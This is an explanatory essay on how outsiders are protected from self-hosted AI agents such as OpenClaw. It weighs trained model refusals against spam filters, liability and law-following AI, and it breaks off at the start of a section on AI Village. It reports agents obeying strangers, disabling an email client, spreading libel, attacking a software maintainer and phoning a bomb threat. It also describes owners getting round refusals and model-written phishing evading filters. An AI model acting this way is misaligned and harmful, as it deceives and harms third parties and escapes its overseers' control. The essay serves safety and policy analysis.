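# Protecting Outsiders from AI Agents: Their Own Defenses or the Agent's Scruples

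## Who stands between a self-hosted agent and the people it affects

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. It can send an email, run a command, place an order or publish a web page, then use the result to choose its next step. Many people use agents through a company's app or website. Others run a self-hosted agent, which they install on their own computer, connect to their own mail and chat accounts, and leave running. The owner of a self-hosted agent is the person who runs it, sets its instructions and picks its model.

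Suppose an owner runs a self-hosted agent on a small computer at home and tells it to buy a second-hand camera. The agent emails a man who has advertised one. He did not install the agent, cannot read its instructions or switch it off, and will not know that a program wrote to him unless the email mentions it. He is an outsider, meaning a person or organisation that the agent affects but that neither owns nor instructs it. The email may be civil, or it may contain an invented rival offer or a threat to post a bad review if he won't lower the price. Unless something stops a dishonest or threatening email, he has to put up with it, and what could stop it depends largely on how the agent works.

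### The parts of a self-hosted agent

OpenClaw is probably the best-known self-hosted agent. The developer Peter Steinberger released the free, open-source program in November 2025. It took off in late January 2026 and gathered millions of installations within days, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. OpenClaw contains no language model. Its core is a gateway, a program that runs continuously and connects a model the owner chooses to chat services, email, files and the web. The gateway can run on a home computer or a rented machine in a data centre.

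In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents with their own email accounts and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. They explain that the model carries nothing over between sessions, so whatever distinguishes one agent from another is stored in plain text files, which the gateway gives the model on every turn. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists separate files for operating instructions, persona and limits, information about the owner, and notes on local tools. The agent also writes its own memory as text, in a daily log and a file of longer-lasting notes.

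When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the gateway carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. An agent with the usual tools can run any command, change files, reach the network and, in the words of OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, "send messages to anyone (if given channel access)".

The remaining part is the schedule, which lets an agent act when nobody has spoken to it. In early 2026 OpenClaw used a "heartbeat", a prompt every thirty minutes to work through a checklist. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary automation jobs have since replaced it, though a new installation still gets a "Proactive check" every half hour that reports to the owner. Shapira and colleagues found, however, that their agents hardly ever used the schedule to pursue a goal unless a person had told them to, and kept coming back for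 instructions. Scheduled tasks also often failed to run, so a bug may explain some of that passivity.

OpenClaw's default files instruct the agent to ask before it writes to the camera seller. *AGENTS.md*, a starting set of operating instructions, lists emails, tweets and public posts under "Ask first", and the template for *SOUL.md*, the persona file, has a line about checking before outbound actions that nobody requested. But these are only instructions for a model to read, and anyone with access to the files can delete them, including the agent. The *SOUL.md* template lets the agent change that file, provided that it tells the owner.

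The settings, which the gateway enforces whatever the model produces, are more permissive than the files. By default, the gateway runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's developers defend as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. An agent with the messaging tool can write across all its connected services unless the owner restricts it. Incoming messages are more restricted by default: OpenClaw's *Security* explains that on most channels, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code and the gateway does not process the message. The developers' threat model treats strangers as people who might trick the agent or pry into the owner's data, which is natural in a security guide for owners. It does not cover the camera seller, who might need protection from the agent.

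### Hosted products and private machines

Several parties share control of a hosted product. When an airline puts a chatbot on its website, one company trains the model, the airline decides what the chatbot is for, and passengers type questions into it. Passengers cannot rewrite the airline's instructions, and the airline has a reputation to lose. When someone runs an agent on their own machine, the same person decides what it is for and gives it requests.

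The company that runs the model can also watch what goes through it. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent*, an August 2026 guide, opens with this as a reason to self-host, because a hosted agent's user has their files and prompts all pass through servers that somebody else controls. When an owner leaves for more privacy, the camera seller loses the one party that might have noticed something wrong.

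How much of that oversight an owner escapes depends on which model the agent uses. Many self-hosted agents call a company's model over the internet, so the company's rules still apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers developers who reach its Claude models through a programming interface as well as people who use its apps. It forbids spam, harassment and passing a bot off as a human being, and these bans protect outsiders. A team at the company monitors use and can warn a customer, slow the service down or close the account. The gateway sends the instruction files with every turn, so the company receives them, along with the model's request to send the camera email. The company cannot see what happens on the seller's side or anything the owner does with another model.

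This kind of policing does catch people. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its usage policies, including scammers and covert influence operations. But these were organised networks, and the same monitoring may not pick up one nasty email about a camera.

A company's last resort is to close the account, but a self-hosted agent can survive that. In March 2026 Anthropic limited Pro and Max subscribers' use of Claude in open agent platforms. The restriction had nothing to do with misconduct, but it affected owners much as a ban would. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), published that month, included instructions for owners who had been "cut off". They could change a few lines of configuration to move their agents to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone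 can download, run and alter. Hugging Face distributes such models, and one that the guide suggests for home use runs on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. OpenClaw's *Local models* describes a configuration in which a hosted model does the work and a local one takes over when the provider returns an error, as it could well do after closing an account.

When an open-weight model runs on the owner's machine, no model company receives the text or can stop the agent. OpenClaw's developers warn that local models lack the safety filters that hosted providers apply. If the owner instead rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company receives the text and can monitor it as much as it chooses. A downloaded model keeps its training, so if its developer trained it to decline to threaten people, it will tend to decline on a private machine too, at least until somebody modifies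 it.

### Four places to stop a harm

A threatening email to the camera seller can be stopped by the agent, its owner, an intermediary that handles the message, or the seller himself.

A self-hosted agent might avoid harming outsiders because of its model's dispositions, which are trained tendencies to act or decline to act in certain ways. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how developers produce them. After its first round of training, a model imitates text from the internet, and no particular set of values governs the result. Developers then train it on prompts paired with preferred responses, and after that on scores from a second model that has learned to judge outputs. Each stage makes some responses more probable and others less. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, states Anthropic's aim of creating a model that helps the people it works with, and society,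 while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Such training sometimes works. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But training doesn't guarantee a refusal, and the developers of OpenClaw advise owners to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to rely first on limits to who can reach the agent and where it can act.

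The owner can read drafts before they go out, require approval for each message, or give the agent no email account. All of this takes attention, which the owner presumably hoped to save by running an agent.

Next come gatekeepers, the intermediaries an agent must pass through to reach outsiders, such as a mail provider, a stockbroker, or a site that hosts software projects. At the far end is the seller, who can delete the message or insist on a phone call before he believes in the rival offer. Many of the protections at these two points are recipient-side defenses, measures taken by or for the outsider that work whatever the agent is inclined to do. Examples include the spam filter at the seller's mail company and a volunteer's review of code that an agent has submitted. Such defenses can also produce false positives, which are legitimate messages, visitors or orders that are wrongly blocked.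 If the filter bins an honest offer, the seller loses a buyer and probably never finds out.

A model company doesn't fit neatly into any of the four places. It shapes the agent by training the model, and it can pressure the owner by threatening to act against their account, but it does not stand between the agent and the seller's inbox.

The law does not stand between an agent and the people it affects either, since a lawsuit comes only after an email has done its damage. But the law can give people a reason to take care beforehand, because they know they may have to pay. Riedl and Desai show how this works for human agents, the people who act for somebody else in business. If a client allows $100 for a delivery and the agent spends $150 without authority, the agent owes the difference. More serious misconduct can bring criminal penalties. These penalties can't deter software, which has no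 money to lose, so the law has to give the owner, or a company further up the supply chain, a reason to take care.

Agency law also encourages agents to disclose whom they act for, so that the other side can decide whether to deal with that person and knows whom to hold responsible. Riedl and Desai criticize computer science for mostly modelling the agent and its user and neglecting the third party. The camera seller, who has an email from a program but doesn't know whose program it is, is a fair example of that third party.

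### Harm the owner wants and harm nobody asked for

The threat to the seller could have come about in two ways. The owner may have told the agent to frighten the seller into a lower price, which is misuse, or harm that the owner intends. Or the owner may have typed only "get it cheap" and the agent came up with the threat itself, which is unprompted harm, or harm the agent does without the owner asking for it. Riedl and Desai similarly distinguish the "bad tool", which lets ill-intentioned people do more damage faster, from the "errant tool", which exceeds its user's wishes. The match is not exact, since many of their errant tools hurt only the user, like the shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. One example they borrow is closer to unprompted harm. Someone asks an agent how to get out of a boring class, and it phones in a bomb threat.

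It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent's owner prompted the harm it did, as it was when an AI agent attacked a maintainer of the matplotlib software library in February 2026. Harm can also follow a stranger's instruction, without any prompting from the owner. Shapira and colleagues saw their agents comply with people who had no authority over them.

The protections depend on which of the two it is. An owner who never wanted the seller threatened has no motive to weaken the model's disposition, and he would be glad if the agent asked him before sending the message. With misuse, the owner is the source of the trouble, and he controls both the agent and its settings. He can make the agent less scrupulous by rewriting its instruction files, which leaves the model's training alone but can change its conduct a good deal. He can also switch to another model, including, as Riedl and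 Desai note, one that never went through the later stages of training. If the model is open-weight, he can retrain it. Owners who mean no harm make some of these changes too. OpenClaw's guide to the persona file recommends editing it when an agent sounds "bland, hedgy, or weirdly corporate", and such an edit can also remove a limit on what the agent may do to strangers.

A filter at the seller's mail company checks the message and where it came from, not the owner's motive, but the motive may still affect what gets through. An owner who means harm can test the filter and adjust. An agent that has merely gone wrong doesn't try to get past the filter, but its one strange email comes from a real person's ordinary account, so there may be little for the filter to catch.

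In 2025, Riedl and Desai thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless objective would choose a plan that overtly hurt anyone, because training had made models better at inferring what people leave unsaid. The agents that Shapira and colleagues ran a few months later cast some doubt on that view. One agent, pressed to keep a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. Others passed on libellous claims. The researchers were trying to break the agents, so these cases show that such failures happen but give little evidence of how often. Measured refusal rates are better evidence of that.

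OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who abuse its models may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so a refusal from one may not stop them. The same questions apply whether the harm is a flood of unwanted email, a false order on a stock exchange or an attack on a volunteer's reputation. Did the agent's own reluctance stop it, or did something that would have worked without that reluctance? Who was harmed by what got through?

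## The argument over whether safety belongs in the model

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and before a release they pay testers to try to get past the refusals. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and doctoral student Sayash Kapoor argued that this work can do little to stop people who mean harm. If they are right, the man selling his camera should expect little protection from the training of whatever model is emailing him, and more from his mail provider.

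### Why the model cannot tell

Their main example is phishing, in which a scammer's email gets somebody to open a harmful attachment or type a password into a fake web page. Suppose the email tells an office worker that a deadline is hours away and that she must open the attached file. Honest colleagues send emails like that every day. Only the file makes this one an attack, and a scammer who asks a model to write the email has no reason to show it the file, so the model receives what looks like a request for an ordinary work email. To be sure of never helping a phisher, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, which would also shut out everybody who uses it for marketing.

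This differs from the usual complaint about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might be able to fix those. A phisher doesn't need a jailbreak, because he decides what the model sees and can leave out the incriminating part. Someone spreading disinformation could do the same, by having a model that never writes a false sentence summarise real news stories and then posting the summaries with a misleading comment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to put people off vaccines.

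So they want the main defenses to sit where attackers put a model's output to use. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known bad web addresses, which check a message whether a person or a model wrote it. Model companies would still have a role, but it would be closer to investigating misuse after the fact. A company that hosts a model can look back over an account's hundreds of requests, perhaps with a finished attack to compare them with, which is much easier than judging a single request as it arrives. They also want testers to find out what attackers can newly do with a model, so that defenders get some warning, instead of asking whether anyone can misuse it, since the answer is always yes. They think independent testers should do this, because a developer that found a misuse it couldn't fix would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

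Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so training models to refuse to produce them makes sense. They first listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nudes, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify. That correction is probably the most useful part of the essay because it supplies a test. A model that can't tell good requests from bad ones can reasonably refuse both if honest users lose little.

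That test protects the camera seller better against some tactics than others. A threat to post a bad review unless he drops the price is obvious from the text, and a model that refused to write any such threat would inconvenience almost no honest buyers. But an invented rival offer reads exactly like a real one. If the owner types that he can get the same camera elsewhere for half the price, the model can't check whether that's true.

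Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, replied that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepted a number of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but thought their claim too sweeping. He argued that the model is sometimes the sensible place to intervene, and that sometimes the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it is better. The choice, in his view, requires a careful look at the particular harm, and a blanket rule against either doesn't help. The disagreement is milder than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had made exceptions and had said that training models to refuse was not useless.

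The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* takes a position between them. It finds many of the criticisms of model-centred safety compelling, but recommends starting from a harm and working back to every place where somebody could prevent it. In one of its examples, Hurricane Katrina, attention to the levee that broke led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. People who rely entirely on a spam filter could similarly overlook other ways to prevent harm.

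### The restatement of 2025

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument again in a much longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay treats AI as a powerful technology comparable to electricity, not as a separate species. Its phishing example is more elaborate than their earlier one. The attacker's software scans social media for personal details, picks out people who have posted a lot about themselves, writes each of them a message, and then uses the stolen passwords to exploit their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these steps is malicious in itself, which is hard to accept for the last one. But their main point holds for the others, because the harm comes from how the steps fit together, and only the attacker's own code contains that information.

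Narayanan and Kapoor also consider giving the model access to a user's personal information so that it could better guess the user's intentions. They argue that this would reduce security overall because it violates least privilege, the rule that a program should be able to reach only what its task requires. A model that can read someone's private files gives a thief one more way to get at them.

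In 2024 they wrote mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to other failures. By 2025 they also argued that the primary defense against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, should be downstream of the model.

### An agent that sees the whole job

Both essays describe a model that answers one request at a time for someone who keeps the plan elsewhere. In a self-hosted agent, the model often sees the plan on every turn, in its instructions and notes. Suppose an owner tells such an agent to collect passwords from the staff of a local firm and leaves it running for a week. The agent looks up the staff, chooses one, builds a fake login page, writes the email that links to it and reads whatever comes back. The same model writes both the page and the email, so it can refuse this job without refusing to write emails in general.

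The missing-context argument fails for that agent, but it can be repaired, because an owner who means harm still controls what the model sees. He can write in the instruction file that the firm has hired him to test its staff with a mock phishing email, a service real security companies sell. He can also have one model write the email and another build the page, and he can edit the agent's memory. With some effort, a careful criminal can therefore put a model back in the position that Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2024. Lazy and impulsive people mostly won't bother, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that alignment can make misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers.

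An agent that runs for days can also lose context without anyone tricking it, because its notes may be incomplete. If a stranger has twice asked to be left alone and the agent never wrote that down, the model may treat its next email to him as first contact.

The security objection to giving the model more context is also weaker for self-hosted agents. Least privilege is good advice for system designers, but the owner of a self-hosted agent has usually ignored it already to make the agent useful. The risk of theft exists whether or not the model is trained to weigh what it reads before acting on a request.

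Missing context matters least when the owner never wanted any harm. If he typed only "get it cheap" and the model threatens the seller, nobody has hidden anything from it. Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons for relying on defenses outside the model in such cases. Hardened defenses help against a misbehaving AI as well as against a criminal, and organisations don't give a system serious decisions until it has done well on smaller ones. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, it would be shut down immediately and redesigned. They were writing about catastrophes, but this also seems a reasonable account of how a company tests a product. It is less reassuring when a hobbyist installs an agent and connects it to his email within hours. Nobody has tried the agent on less important work, so the first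 stranger it writes to bears the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought reviewing an account's history was a more promising way to catch misuse than training the model, but it has a similar weakness. They proposed that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers are the hosts, so they would have to report their own misuse.

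### Building agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, makes the fullest argument for putting protection into the agent. It considers agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as an expert would, and distinguishes two ways they could be loyal to their owners. A law-following AI serves its owner but refuses illegal orders, and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves its owner's interests.

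A henchman would decide whether to break a law by weighing the likely consequences on somebody else's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse for him than a slower trip, and to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it.

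O'Keefe and colleagues argue that punishing the owner afterwards isn't enough, partly because much human restraint doesn't depend on what happens to the boss. An employee who gets a criminal order can go to prison for carrying it out, and may simply think it wrong. The law of agency relies on this restraint. It gives agents no duty to obey unlawful instructions, and the boss's order does not excuse them from personal liability. Software faces no such penalty. It might also make a better accomplice than a person, because it has no selfish reason to testify against its owner and the owner may be able to erase its memory. It could even hide the crime from the owner, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. Punishment also requires somebody to detect the act, prove what caused the harm and find a defendant with money, and O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this will happen reliably.

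Their other reason is that the law already uses more than punishment to control artificial actors. States charter corporations only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. They want similar controls on agents, which would work like a speed bump that slows drivers whether or not the police are watching.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a company's own moral values as the standard because legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about what they mean. When a company trains in values of its own choosing, people who don't share them will object, as many did in early 2024 when Google's image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, makes it a misdemeanor to make a false written statement to obtain property, and the invented rival offer in the camera seller's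 case seems to qualify. The crime requires a guilty state of mind, but they suggest judging an agent by the false statement itself, without first settling whether software can know that something is false. An agent that followed only the law could still send a merely contemptuous email, which is legal.

O'Keefe sketched the idea in online posts in 2022, before the article, and a commenter on *Law-Following AI 1* objected that it was redundant, because an AI that followed human preferences would comply with any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe answered that he meant a defined set of rules, not every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it to pursue their goals. His answer seems right from an outsider's point of view, because a self-hosted agent follows its owner's preferences, and the outsider may need protection from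 them.

Another question is whether developers can align an agent to the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines the technical feasibility of doing so, along with the proposal's legal foundations. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves write that current training methods often fail in leading models and offer no strong guarantee for more advanced ones.

The most important objection for private owners is that liability may give them reason enough to keep their agents in line. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), some of the more than forty scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025 thought courts could achieve this by adapting the rules that make employers answer for their employees. Others were sceptical because of insurance. If an insurer pays the damages, liability makes people more careful only when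 the insurer prices the risk accurately or gets its customers to reduce it, and cybersecurity insurers do not seem to have improved anyone's practices much. Few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human staff. The case for law-following AI is therefore strongest in government and weaker for a private person's agent, such as one haggling over a camera.

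### An owner who can change the model

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined extortion in 2028. A 16-year-old boasts in an online chat group that the $1,000 he put into a cryptocurrency is now worth more than $100,000. Another member of the group is an agent that criminals have told to look for people like him. It traces his real identity, fakes compromising pictures of him and threatens to send them to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90 percent of the holding, which he does.

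A disposition to obey the law would have prevented this, but the criminals chose the agent. They would have passed over a model with that disposition, or trained the disposition out of an open-weight model. The example shows how much harm a henchman could do, but not that building law-following agents would stop people who want one.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe every built-in legal constraint as a tax on the owner's goals. They expect a healthy demand for henchmen, including from ordinary people who wouldn't mind their agents cutting a few legal corners. Much of their final argument is therefore about making henchmen hard to own and use. Lawmakers could impose duties on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses one. The law could let people cancel bad contracts that a henchman talked them into. Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack proof of lawful conduct,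 and chip makers could design chips that won't run uncertified agents.

All of these measures act from outside the agent, and several would work even on an agent with no scruples. If an invented offer had pushed the seller into a low price, he could undo the sale, provided he discovered the lie and could find the buyer. If he had his own agent, it too could refuse uncertified counterparts, a recipient-side defense much like a spam filter. The chip proposal would probably help him least, because it depends on specialised hardware that is mostly in large data centres, and a modest open-weight model can run on a home computer.

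An owner also loses little by switching models. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that openly available models were at most a few months behind the best. A model's disposition to refuse therefore does little to protect outsiders from a determined owner, beyond putting the owner to the trouble of changing models. For small harms that may still be enough. Someone whose agent refuses to bully a seller over a camera is not very likely to retrain a model. And when an agent would cause harm unprompted, the owner has no wish to get around its disposition against doing so.

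### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and with making language models fit to sell. O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following agents to complement liability rather than replace it. Neither side expects a model's refusal to stop a wrongdoer who can turn to another model. Both want companies to disclose more, whether about how people misuse their models or about which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

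Narayanan and Kapoor differ more with O'Keefe and colleagues over what a government may demand before any harm has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. They object that such rules burden the makers of a tool instead of the people who abuse it, and that serious enforcement would eventually require licensing open-weight models. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and got better at issuing fixes, without restricting access to computers. A chip that runs only certified agents would fall under the kind of policy they oppose. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that approval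 rules for private developers could seriously damage innovation and personal liberty, and they are unsure what private parties should have to prove in advance.

Outsiders can't easily rely on resilience either. Narayanan and Kapoor recall when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline, and they expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and admit that the American government has a weak record on the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. A private person selling a camera has no security staff, so he depends on the defenses of his mail provider and other gatekeepers.

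## Email: spam filters and unsolicited messages from AI agents

The camera seller's mail provider already protects him from a lot of unwanted email. Google claims in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware before it reaches Gmail users, including nearly 10 million spam emails every minute. If that is right, at most about 10,000 spam emails a minute get through. Google can count only the failures it learns about, for instance when a user reports one, so the filters probably perform somewhat worse than it claims.

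An agent's owner can't alter the recipient's spam filter. But engineers built these filters mainly to stop people who send millions of messages, and an agent may send only one.

### What the mail provider checks

The sending computer fills in the "From" line of an email, so a scammer can put somebody else's address there. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require senders to use authentication systems that make this harder. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published. A scammer could still pass both checks for his own domain while showing the reader a different one. DMARC (Domain-based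 Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) prevents this by requiring the domain that passed to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

These checks verify which domain an email came from, but not whether it is honest. A self-hosted agent that writes from its owner's Gmail account passes them because Google's servers send and sign the message. The seller at least knows that the address is real, so he can block it.

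Providers also keep a reputation for each domain and IP address that sends mail, based largely on how recipients treated earlier messages. Google tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. It also advises new senders to increase their volume slowly, because a sudden jump can damage their reputation. Reputation tracking forces professional spammers to keep finding new domains and machines, but it does little about an agent on an account that its owner has used politely for ten years. The agent inherits the clean record, and its first unpleasant emails arrive before anyone has complained. If the owner has his own domain, later complaints will also count against his ordinary mail, which gives him some reason to supervise the agent.

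Spam filters also examine a message's text. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes how a filter scores each message and treats anything above a threshold as spam. Some of the filter's rules stay fixed, while others change as spammers find ways around them.

Naive Bayes is the classic method for learning such a score from examples. Suppose that "refinance" appears in 40 of every 100 spam messages and 1 of every 100 good ones, and that the filter starts by treating spam and good mail as equally likely. A message containing the word is then spam with a probability of 40/41, or 97.6%. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other, which lets the filter multiply the odds from each word. A second word with the same frequencies raises the odds of spam from 40:1 to 1,600:1.

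Another email might ask whether the camera is still for sale and whether Saturday would suit. "Camera" and "Saturday" are probably about as common in spam as in good mail, so each multiplies the odds of spam by roughly one and the score stays near 50%. A filter that also counts the absence of "refinance" multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.99, which lowers the score to 38%. A personal, well-written email that invents a rival offer gets the same score as an honest one.

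A filter that blocked every message containing "refinance" would also block 1% of honest emails, so a provider has to combine many signals and set a high threshold. Newer filters also do more than count words. Google reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a language model it had trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam than before. After a year of such changes, users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. A language model can interpret a whole email, but it still has only the email to judge by, and a dishonest email may be worded like an ordinary one.

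The large providers add rules for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as a domain that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that does so once keeps that status permanently. Bulk senders must use all three authentication systems and put a one-click unsubscribe link in their marketing mail. Since November 2025 Google has enforced these requirements more strictly, rejecting mail outright for some failures. According to *Best Practices*, an online guide for senders, Yahoo announced similar rules alongside Google in 2023, and in May 2025 Microsoft began rejecting mail that broke its own rules.

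A self-hosted agent can annoy a lot of people while sending far fewer than 5,000 messages a day. Google's sender rules also don't cover mail to Workspace accounts, the paid Gmail accounts that many organisations use, although those accounts have spam filters too.

### What a message has to earn

Most spammers are in it for the money, so defenders can beat them by making spam unprofitable, even if some of it still arrives. Sending pays if

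pass rate × response rate × profit per sale > cost per message,

where the pass rate is the share of messages that reach an inbox and the response rate is the share of those that lead to a sale.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often spam reaches inboxes and brings people to a purchase page by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy and counted the visitors. About 350 million emails brought 28 people to the purchase page, or one for every 12.5 million messages. Filters accounted for much of the loss. Of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

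The Computer Crime Research Center gives the average order as around $100. Kanich and colleagues put a spammer's commission at 40 to 50%, so the 28 sales would have earned at most about $1,400. They also cite an estimate of just under $80 to send a million spam emails, which would put the campaign's cost at about $28,000. Someone who hired the network at that price would have lost nearly all his money. The campaign made financial sense only for someone with far lower costs, such as the people who controlled the hijacked computers.

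Suppose that a model can find a particular person and write them an email for five cents, and that a sale still brings in $50. The sender then needs one sale per 1,000 messages to break even, where the retail customer of 2008 needed one per 625,000. But a far larger share of these emails arrive and get a response, which helps offset the higher cost.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) covers both attack and defense. The earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), reports an experiment with 101 people. In it, 12% of recipients clicked a link in generic scam emails, and 54% clicked a link in emails from an automated tool that first searched the internet for information about its target. Emails by human experts also had a 54% click rate.

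If 86% of the tailored emails reach an inbox and 54% of recipients click, one clicker in about 460 has to buy for the sender to break even. People in an experiment may click more freely than strangers do. If only 1% click, one clicker in nine has to buy, which is much harder but possible for a good offer. The pass rate matters just as much. If a filter let through only 1% of these emails, one in ten of the people they reached would have to buy, and hardly any honest business does that well with strangers.

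The inequality leaves out the recipient's time. In May 2026, *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) described a sharp increase in emails promoting new projects. Each project's owner had evidently told an AI to find about 500 writers and video makers and send each a customised message from the owner's account. The connections they drew to the recipient's own work were strained. At five cents each, 500 emails cost $25. If every recipient spends a minute on one, the owner has used more than eight hours of other people's time. Some of the projects were hobbies, and their owners may not have calculated whether the emails were profitable.

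### Filters against mail that a model wrote

The 86% comes from a test at Teesside University. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* describes how researchers had GPT-4o write 63 phishing emails and sent them to accounts at three providers. Gmail let 86% through, Outlook 96% and Yahoo 10%. Google advertises that Gmail blocks 99.9%, and both numbers could be right. Google's figure covers billions of messages a day, most of them presumably crude and repetitive, so a filter could miss nearly every careful email without changing that figure much. The Teesside sample is small and comes from one model, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the gap between Yahoo and the other two is too wide to put down to chance, and the seller probably didn't choose his provider for its spam filter.

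Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran a broader test of ten phishing detectors, five from academic researchers and five from industry. Nine did worse on model-written mail than on human-written mail. Chen and colleagues scored the detectors with a correlation coefficient, on which 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing. The detector that did best on human-written phishing scored 0.78 there and 0.53 on model-written phishing. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human-written and model-written emails came from different collections, and that other differences between them may account for part of the drop.

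Their analysis suggests a reason. Phishing emails written by people use techniques such as appeals to authority more than honest emails do, and a detector can use that difference. In model-written mail the difference largely disappeared, because models make honest emails more persuasive too. The best industrial detector also seemed to depend on cruder signs. Urgent wording was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the phishing emails it missed than in those it caught. A scammer who asks a model for a calm, friendly email therefore has a better chance of getting past it than one who asks for an email that sets a deadline.

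Spammers can also use a model to reword their existing emails. According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), earlier researchers tested filters including Gmail's and found that detection accuracy dropped substantially when a model rephrased phishing emails.

Defenders can use models too. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the legitimate ones. Current models would probably catch more. The false-positive result is much weaker evidence, because a filter that wrongly flagged one honest email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 18 right. The models also did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its intention. A filter prompted to look for suspicious emails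 may catch more scams, but it might also discard more unusual emails from honest strangers.

### The AI Village emails

All of these tests used phishing, where somebody intends the harm. AI Village is a better test of unprompted harm. The non-profit Sage runs this public experiment, in which AI agents work on open-ended goals using their own computers, internet access and email accounts. Sage acts as the owner, and the agents use models from several companies.

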